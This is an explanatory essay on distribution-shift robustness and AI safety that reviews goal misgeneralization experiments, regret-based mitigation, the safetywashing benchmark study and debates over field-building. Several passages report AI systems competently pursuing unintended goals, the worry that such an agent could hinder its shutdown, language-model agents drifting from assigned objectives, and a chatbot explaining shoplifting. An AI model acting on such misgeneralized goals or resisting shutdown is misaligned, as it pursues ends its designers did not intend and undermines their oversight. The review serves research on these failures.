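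The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that a model's performance can still drop abruptly under large shifts, such as a move to another language or to very specialized jargon.

CLINC150 remains in use. A July 2026 paper on detecting out-of-scope requests with *MiniLM* embeddings evaluates on it. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses it to test whether language models can sort requests into groups, and counts the out-of-scope requests as belonging to no group. Two earlier papers on the same task left out those requests, which were what distinguished CLINC150 from earlier datasets.

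Language models have also changed how detectors work. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, reports that fine-tuning a model on familiar text can improve detection, and describes a method that uses the ratio of a text's probabilities under a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy. Both models give repeated phrases a high probability, so repetition should affect the ratio less than it affects perplexity. The ratio also comes close to what Li and colleagues said a detector needs, with the pretrained model representing text from all other sources.

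Some researchers now apply these methods to failures more specific to language models. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next word as a classification problem, so that they can use modified OOD scores to detect false statements in a model's reasoning. They report strong accuracy without extra training. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests detectors of harmful prompts on datasets they weren't trained on, such as a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper's own detector loses 4 to 8 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall, when the dataset changes. Its relative loss is smaller than that of the two methods it was compared with, but an operator who installed it would still get worse results on new kinds of prompts than the original test suggested.

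## Can a system keep its abilities under a shift but pursue the wrong goal?

Researchers score image and text benchmarks by counting a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. People who study AI agents, which take a series of actions instead of choosing a single label, object that this count mixes two different failures. In a new situation, an agent may no longer be able to do anything useful, or it may keep acting skillfully but toward an outcome its designers didn't intend.

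### Two axes of robustness

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment. The note came out of work on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training favors models that score well on the designers' objective, so a mesa-optimizer should do what they want on the training distribution. In a new situation, it can lose its abilities, or it can competently achieve a different objective that gave the same results as the designers' objective during training.

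Mikulik argued that more robustness is not always better. An agent that gets confused in a new situation may do less harm than one that stays competent and pursues the wrong objective, because the competent one might, for example, hinder people's attempts to shut it down. Researchers usually measure robustness as one number, the drop in performance under shift, which doesn't distinguish a loss of competence from a change of objective. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way yet to measure the two separately.

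Mikulik matched his two failures to what Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) then defined each axis. An agent's behavioral objective is what it appears to be optimizing, or formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a goal from behavior, would recover. An agent has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioral objective even off the training distribution. It has objective robustness if the best way to achieve its behavioral objective would also serve the objective used in training. Researchers now usually call a failure of objective robustness alone "goal misgeneralization", a term that Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed. This differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing.

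### What an error count leaves out

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) lists several image classifiers from earlier work that can be viewed as pursuing the wrong goal. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and half of each kind are photographed with a ruler. A classifier that detects every ruler and ignores the lesions would score 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. Accuracy on this test therefore doesn't distinguish a classifier that detects rulers perfectly but pursues the wrong goal from one that is broken.

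Errors on ImageNet-C and most of WILDS don't show whether a model has lost an ability or is competently tracking the wrong feature. If a network gets half of the foggy pictures wrong, it may be unable to make out shapes in fog, or it may be reliably identifying the backgrounds. The classifier that Koh and colleagues trained on online comments did badly on harmless comments that mention certain groups, but it may have been very good at recognizing those mentions.

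A score far below chance suggests that a model has kept its abilities but is following the wrong rule, because a model that had merely lost its abilities should do about as well as guessing. BERT scored 0% on some of the HANS sentence pairs, and McCoy and colleagues could explain this because they had built the test around a specific wrong rule. ImageNet-C isn't built around such a rule, and with 1,000 classes a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a score below chance.

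Whether a classifier fails because it lost an ability or because it pursued the wrong goal often makes little practical difference, since a wrong label does the same harm either way. The distinction matters more for agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only risks accidents. This claim is about the worst case, and an incompetent power grid controller could still do far more damage than a competent agent with the wrong goal in a video game.

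### The coin experiment

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts how an agent acts in an environment so that it collects more of a numerical reward that its designers chose. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets little of this reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On the first, the system is an agent that aims at some reward function *R*. On the second, it is a device that follows a fixed rule *d* without any aim. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand (η):

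$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A system's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of behavior. In the table's second and third columns, a lower number means a better explanation.

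| Behavior | −log *p* as an agent | −log *p* as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal at its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four correctly, but these are clear cases that the researchers scripted themselves. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For trained agents, they had to guess the behavioral objective from what the agents did.

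The main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Training on a large variety of generated levels made the agents skillful, but it did not favor one goal over the other.

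They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that can't see the coin would touch it by accident. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than such an agent would. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained this way earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

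In one of several variants that Langosco and colleagues tried, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse stopped relying on location only when the cheese's position varied over a quite large region around the corner during training. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the goal was defined by color or shape.

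In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys and was tested with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

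CoinRun also shows how hard it can be to identify which wrong goal an agent has learned. The training method uses a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 trials. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the agent.

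### DeepMind's wider definition

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with training from scratch. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one. The capability requirement makes this stricter than Langosco and colleagues' definition, since it rules out a model that couldn't have done the intended task anyway. Shah and colleagues describe their definition of capability as provisional.

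Their language-model example uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables by asking the user for each value and then answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered only after the user responded. The samples were consistent with both "ask for whatever you need" and "always ask something first".

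Another agent shows both incompetent and competent failure. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles well and followed the bot, even though it could observe its own negative rewards the whole time. It did far worse than a random policy, and clearly worse than when it got stuck.

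Shah and colleagues didn't design that example; the behavior had turned up in an existing agent. But they say that many of their examples were "deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization" and reveal little about how likely it is in practice. The only other example they didn't design is a chatbot that explained how to steal from a grocery store. They are unsure whether it counts as goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred harmful but informative ones.

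### Training on the cases that separate the goals

The 2% result suggests training on situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. But Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for such situations.

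Ordinary training can miss agents that pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a perfect run through a maze earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns an average of 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can produce this agent. The paper proves more generally that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than how far below the best average training can stop.

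Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible result on a level θ and the agent's own. With *V(π; θ)* as the average reward that policy π earns on that level,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimize that maximum. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese. The paper proves that if an agent's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward in use is also within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets. This resembles group DRO, which trains on the domain with the highest loss, except that the adversary does not favor levels that no agent can solve, because they have a high loss but no regret.

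The proof makes two demanding assumptions, that the adversary can produce every kind of level the agent will meet in use and that the reward is correct on all of them. In practice, regret also has to be estimated. In experiments with three kinds of maze, the goals had to differ on about 10% of levels for ordinary training to work in two of them, and on about 1% in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% prevented the failure in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues claimed only that it greatly improved the result. The strongest regret-based method worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used a program that computed the best possible result for each maze. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests. An agent rarely does well in that game by chance, so the method estimated poorly what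 was achievable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that making a system's abilities more robust without fixing its goal could make outcomes worse. This warning applies to robustness research in general.

Researchers have recently begun to study how often the failure happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained in more than 100 different ways, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether training predicts how an agent will behave under shift. This is closer to the systematic study that Shah and colleagues asked for than any hand-picked example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training can produce a robustly capable agent with the wrong goal when two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but differ sharply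 elsewhere. The proof assumes that the training process may output any robustly capable agent that is optimal in training. Like the 2025 theorem, it doesn't show how likely the failure is.

Language models show related failures. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that gradually abandon an assigned objective during a long task. In simulated stock trading, recent models often abandoned their objective after being given a record of a weaker agent's actions, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient among the models tested. Unlike in CoinRun, the pressure comes from the context and not from an ambiguity in training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain makes it misbehave broadly.

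### Can we separate abilities from goals?

Langosco and colleagues grant that the distinction between abilities and goals is hard to draw in supervised learning, which is how image classifiers are trained. In reinforcement learning, ability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function, but a classifier has no comparable division. In the comments on Mikulik's note, one participant gave the example of a classifier mislabeling an altered picture of a panda, which they considered a pure failure of capability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

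The division between ability and goal is also uncertain for agents. A third comment pointed out that if we observe an imperfect planner and assume that it plans perfectly, we will infer a different goal from the one it was given. A robot that can't find a route to the door would appear to have the goal of standing still. On this view, we can't separate ability from goal by behavior alone. A reply argued that we usually know more about a system than its behavior, and can experiment by fine-tuning or prompting it. This is close to the test that Shah and colleagues later built into their definition.

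The tuning test gives mixed results on the image benchmarks. Fine-tuning nearly solved LAION-C's distortions, so the ability was easy to obtain. It didn't help a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, perhaps because the network lacked the ability or had too few pictures to train on. Neither result identifies a wrong goal that the network was pursuing.

The Alignment Newsletter's comment on Hubinger's definitions raised a different objection, that performance would probably rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. In some later work, the distinction is less clear in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that set their own targets, notes that judging whether a target is reachable is an ability, so better judgment reduces both kinds of failure. Another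 thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which the agent "gets stuck" when the goal or the obstacles move, which is a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' criteria.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and other researchers behind the image benchmarks, suggests that robustness work could move beyond classification to "competent errors", such as booking a flight to the wrong city. The paper gives this idea one sentence, under robustness rather than alignment, and proposes no specific test. Langosco and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to study the problem, and they thank Dan Hendrycks for comments on their drafts.

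Shah and colleagues work through a similar mistake with numbers. An assistant learns a customer's flight preferences from two past bookings. She scores a flight as −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In one booking, she chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her scores for the three are −10, −12 and −13. An assistant that gives +1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and +2 for flying at night scores them 9, 1 and 3, so it matches this booking, and it matches the other one too. But if offered a nonstop day flight costing 5 and a nonstop night flight costing 9, she would choose the day flight and the assistant would buy the night flight.

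## Were robustness gains safety progress or general capability progress?

ResNet-50 classified about 2% of ImageNet-A images correctly, and the best models now classify more than 90% correctly, largely because developers built bigger models and trained them on more images. They would have done both without any interest in safety, so a higher score is evidence that safety research achieved something only if the score rose more than general progress in the field would have raised it.

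### Differential safety progress

Differential safety progress is improvement in a safety property beyond what general capability gains bring. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) adapted the idea from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom into a test for research projects. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) General capabilities, as they use the term, include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They think gains in these have a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. A researcher who raises a safety score by making a model more capable has therefore not clearly reduced existential risk.

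For example, suppose that among ordinary classifiers, the AUROC for detecting anomalies rises by one point for every two points of ImageNet accuracy, and that a model has 76% accuracy and 70% AUROC. One researcher finds a better anomaly score, which raises the AUROC to 78% without changing accuracy. Another builds a larger network with 84% accuracy and 74% AUROC. Both detectors improve on the original, but the larger network's AUROC is exactly what the trend predicts, so its differential progress is zero, compared with eight points for the better anomaly score.

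Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a method improves a safety measure and how it affects a correlate of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. They say a method should improve the balance between the two, and that more cautious researchers can look for methods that have almost no effect on capability. CLIP meets only the first, looser standard. It was more accurate under distribution shift than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, but it was also a much more general model than earlier classifiers.

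The test has the same form as Taori and colleagues' effective robustness, and a method could likewise improve the balance between safety and capability by making the model less capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika rule this out by requiring the safety measure itself to rise.

They apply the test to robustness and anomaly detection. Pretraining and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabeled data, both improve robustness, but the researchers count these techniques as capability advances with a side benefit for safety. They cite their own earlier papers for both examples, which had presented the gains as improvements in robustness. They also plot ImageNet models by accuracy and anomaly detection performance. More accurate ordinary models detect anomalies better, but a detection method can beat this trend without a substantial gain in accuracy.

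Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled out sample questionnaires about particular papers. Adversarial training is easy to distinguish from general capability progress, since it lowers clean accuracy and makes training much more expensive. For the same reason, they marked it as a method that competitive pressure works against, and they noted that most real-world image classification doesn't use it. So the methods that are easiest to recognize as safety work may be the ones that companies have least reason to adopt. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged that Outlier Exposure has little effect on general capabilities, suggesting only that it might help active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label next.

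Their list of 12 research problems has only adversarial robustness under robustness. A year earlier, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had also listed rare extreme events there. Omitting them fits the test, because accuracy on unusual but natural images had been rising along with clean accuracy.

### How the safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances. Hendrycks, by then at the Center for AI Safety, came up with the idea for the study and made the main decisions about its framing, and Steven Basart had worked on ImageNet-A, so they were evaluating their own benchmarks along with other people's. For language models, the procedure had three steps.

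1. They gave each model a capability score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

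2. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores. This measure considers only the order of the models. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the safety ranks of five models, listed from least to most capable, are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The safety and capability ranks differ by 1 for four models and match for the other, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

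3. They compared the result with a threshold. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A safety benchmark with a correlation in this range is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treat anything below 40% as low.

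The 40% cutoff is a judgment, though it lies about two standard deviations below the average for capability tests. It is also hard to apply precisely, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

For image models, the capability score is simply ImageNet accuracy.

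### Results for images and text

The table gives the correlations with capability that Ren and colleagues found.

| Measure | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Image | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based attack on ImageNet pictures | Image | −41.8% |
| Calibration, Brier score | Image | 98.5% |
| Calibration, RMS calibration error | Image | 15.2% |
| ANLI | Text | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Text | 65.5% |
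| The GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE alters | Text | 61.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | Text | −31.4% |
| Jailbreak suffixes found by gradient search | Text | −28.4% |
| Calibration, RMS calibration error | Text | 20.1% |

ImageNet accuracy predicts the ranking of the 63 models tested on ImageNet-A almost perfectly, partly because ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's classes. The correlation might have been lower with a capability score built from several vision tasks, like the multi-task score used for text. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet-A and ANLI may have captured something distinct from general capability in earlier models. This is consistent with the ImageNet-A scores of models weaker than ResNet-50, which do not closely follow ImageNet accuracy.

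The gradient-based attack changes each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, in whatever direction most harms the classifier. The study tested it on a different set of models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. Of the 64 models, 52 are versions of four ResNet designs trained with attacks of varying strength. Training against stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy, so the choice of models probably accounts for much of the negative correlation. The result shows that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring resistance to attack, but it doesn't show that ImageNet-A and the attack would differ by 140 points on the same models.

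The two calibration measures come from the same predictions and give opposite answers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. If *c* is the confidence of a prediction and *a(c)* is the share of predictions at that confidence that are right, the score splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]$$

The left term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The right term shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% toward 100%. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. A model that always reports 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a much better Brier score of 0.049. Someone who compared models by Brier score would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

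Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 for systems whose confidence is calibrated on new data. By RMS calibration error, more capable models are hardly better calibrated even on ordinary test data, so scaling has not been solving this safety problem. On average, this error was 11.5% higher in chat versions of language models than in base versions.

Among text benchmarks, AdvGLUE is a clear case where the safety label adds little. Its tasks, altered with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences, had a 65.5% correlation with general capability, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered tasks. With so few models, that gap could easily be due to chance. ANLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, ranks chat models in much the same order as capability tests do, and training compute predicts that order slightly better than those tests (86.1%). Jailbreak benchmarks correlated negatively with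 capability, but the estimates from 26 models are too uncertain to conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Ren and colleagues distinguish static test sets, such as ImageNet-A and ANLI, from attacks that search for errors in a model. A static set contains the mistakes of an old model, which newer models stop making. The group's own benchmarks had mixed results. ImageNet-A and ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge that Hendrycks led, both correlated highly with general capabilities, while MACHIAVELLI, a test of harmful behavior in text games that he also worked on, correlated negatively.

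### ImageNet-C and relative mCE

Researchers could keep using a benchmark that correlates with capability but agree to norms such as comparing methods only on the same network or reporting a measure that controls for capability. Ren and colleagues consider such norms too weak. In corruption robustness, they write, early work proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted toward measures more correlated with it. They don't name the early measures, but they cite the ImageNet-C paper, which controls for capability with relative mCE, a score that counts only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images.

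They cite only OpenAI's CLIP paper as an example of the drift, and it is a questionable one. Fang and colleagues judged CLIP by its effective robustness, which also controls for capability. The ImageNet-C project's own leaderboard is better evidence of the neglect, because it leaves out relative mCE.

The study gives no correlation for ImageNet-C, but the nine networks from the 2019 paper whose scores appear earlier allow a rough estimate. Their rankings by clean accuracy and by mCE have a correlation of about 96%. With relative mCE the correlation is about 73%, still far above the 40% line. Nine networks is a tiny sample, but there is a reason to expect the pattern to persist. On the stretched probit scale that Miller and colleagues used, AlexNet and ResNet-50 both lose just under 1 unit between clean and corrupted pictures, so neither is more robust by that standard. A network with 90%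 clean accuracy that lost the same amount would fall to about 62%. It would lose 28 percentage points, compared with AlexNet's 35, so its relative mCE would be around 80 even though it was no more robust on this scale. If researchers had kept reporting relative mCE, very accurate models would still have scored better on it because of their accuracy.

### What a correlation across models leaves out

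A 98% correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular method makes one model safer. DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, cut a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-R's renditions and left its accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, which counts as differential progress by the 2022 test. Ren and colleagues accept this point. They cite AugMix, PixMix and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as work that made differential progress, and they concede that even the Brier score may be fair when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model. But they worry that once a correlated benchmark becomes popular, people will train larger models because that is the easiest way to raise their scores.

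Differential progress also depends on what we take as the default. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had a clean error of 22.4% and an mCE of 68.4, but Hendrycks and Dietterich had already measured 22.9% and 68.2 for an ordinary ResNeXt-50. Switching to the newer network would have helped about as much as keeping the old one and adopting AugMix. AugMix improved on the same network trained without it, but the gain was much smaller relative to where network design was already heading. The comparison is rough because the networks were trained separately for the two papers.

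Rank correlations also ignore the size of an improvement. If three models score 10%, 11% and 12% on a safety test in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, though the best model still fails 88% of the time and scaling barely raises the score. A high overall correlation can also hide reversals, as it did on the chest X-rays that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues studied.

A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is a good test, as Ren and colleagues point out. For example, the contaminated test sets for OOD detection penalize better classifiers for recognizing known objects, which would lower the correlation without making the benchmark more relevant to safety.

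The study left out anomaly detection, citing a lack of well-established benchmarks. This is surprising, since the same paper cites the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark when it praises OOD detection researchers for holding the model constant. Anomaly detection is half of what the 2016 agenda asked for under distributional change. The only evidence on it here is the 2022 plot, which shows the correlation but also shows that methods can do better than it predicts.

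Scaling may also improve a property without improving it enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The best score on ImageNet-A, 92.6%, is 1.1 nines. Some of the remaining errors may be faulty labels, but a car or a hospital would need far more nines on hard cases. Ren and colleagues would answer that safety researchers should spend their effort elsewhere if larger models are solving a problem, and leave it to the rest of the field. I think this is right about effort, provided the trend continues to the level that safety requires. But the property would still matter, and scaling helps only people who use the larger models.

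Resistance to attackers is the strongest candidate for a robustness problem that scaling won't solve. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the safety community had often assumed this problem would solve itself as systems grew more capable. They pointed out that attackers could still beat superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, and warned that worst-case robustness might keep lagging behind average performance. The 2024 jailbreak figures are consistent with that warning, but they concern attacks, which ImageNet-C excludes by design.

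### The commercial value of reliability

Another objection is that no useful robustness work can pass the test. Companies avoid using machine learning in many places because it is unreliable, so any method that makes practical systems more robust also makes them more valuable, which brings in money and speeds up development. Ren and colleagues list a version of this argument among the "dubious" ones on both sides of the debate. In their version, self-driving cars are not widespread because they are not robust enough, so making them robust is capability research.

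The answer depends on what counts as a capability. If it means anything that makes AI more valuable, robustness gains are capability progress, but so is nearly all safety work, since customers prefer products that don't harm them. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the narrower meaning of general skill at typical tasks. Better brakes help to sell a car without making its engine stronger, and adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool while lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defender can add that any extra sales from robustness speed up AI development much less than direct work on capabilities does.

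This argument is stronger for adversarial robustness than for the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, most of which came with higher clean accuracy. It also doesn't settle whether total risk falls. A company that halves its cars' error rate in fog and then sends them out on twice as many foggy days will have as many accidents as before. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a similar worry, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They think the field should guard against this, as other industries do.

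### A case for counting distribution shift as safety

By contrast, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) recommends treating distribution shift and OOD detection as safety concerns. The review classified 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they test. It placed 170 among known risks with predefined triggers, such as fixed lists of jailbreak prompts. Only five concerned phenomena that were well documented elsewhere but seldom included in safety evaluations, a group that includes distribution shift and OOD detection. One of the review's examples is CARNOVEL, a driving benchmark whose creators treat failure in unfamiliar conditions as safety-critical.

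The disagreement with the 2024 study is mostly about how to define safety. Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Yu and colleagues treat AI safety as the effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems. On that definition, a car that fails in fog is a safety problem even if the next model will fix it, and people deciding whether to deploy the current car need a test for that failure. The stricter definition is needed when a developer wants to claim credit for the improvement.

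The review also describes a problem that controlling for capability can't solve. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass rate, which ignores how severe each failure is and how often its conditions occur. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk once real-world prevalence is included. ImageNet-C's mCE and relative mCE have the same limitation, because both count mistaking one breed of terrier for another as much as mistaking an ambulance for a snowplow.

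## Did the safety framing broaden the field or divert it from alignment?

Even a benchmark that mostly tracks general capability could have helped safety indirectly by bringing people and money to a small field. It could also have done harm if it led researchers to treat ordinary engineering as safety work and neglect harder problems. Alignment researchers worry about this because they study what a system tries to do, which ImageNet-C scores don't measure.

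### Arguments for a broad field

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete and tractable, and so "spur large community research efforts". In their view, once many people work on a safety problem, concern about it becomes normal and the precedents set can last. Their example is the early internet, whose protocols often ignored security, and which is still far less secure than it could have been.

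They also reject the demand that every safety project be directly linked to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many causes, such as a weak safety culture, expensive safety features and pressure to compete, and research can reduce risk by changing any of these. This is a reasonable account of accidents, but it makes the case for a broad field hard to test, since almost any work on reliable systems might improve safety culture a little.

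Their summary of how the parts of the field fit together is

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}$$

Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability to it. The equation applies to one hazard at a time, and its multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. If we read it literally, halving vulnerability to a hazard does as much good as halving the hazard itself, so someone who is better at robustness research should do that. This reasoning doesn't extend across different hazards. Making a classifier robust to fog reduces its vulnerability to fog but does nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal.

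Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that if people equate AI safety with existential risk, researchers who care about safety for other reasons may stay away, the public may misunderstand the field, and people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures. They add that existential risk still deserves study. Yu and colleagues think that calling a known technical problem, such as distribution shift, a safety concern makes more people responsible for it and motivates stricter evaluation.

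### Workshops, prizes and grants

In December 2022, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on the four areas set out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* page lists Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Carlini among the five organizers. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. The organizers believed that no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had explicitly discussed such risks. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised the prizes and directed readers to a course on the subject.

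Half of the prize money rewarded people for connecting their research to larger risks, which the papers on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A had not done. The organizers evidently wanted robustness researchers to consider those risks, and the prizes suggest they didn't expect researchers to do so unprompted.

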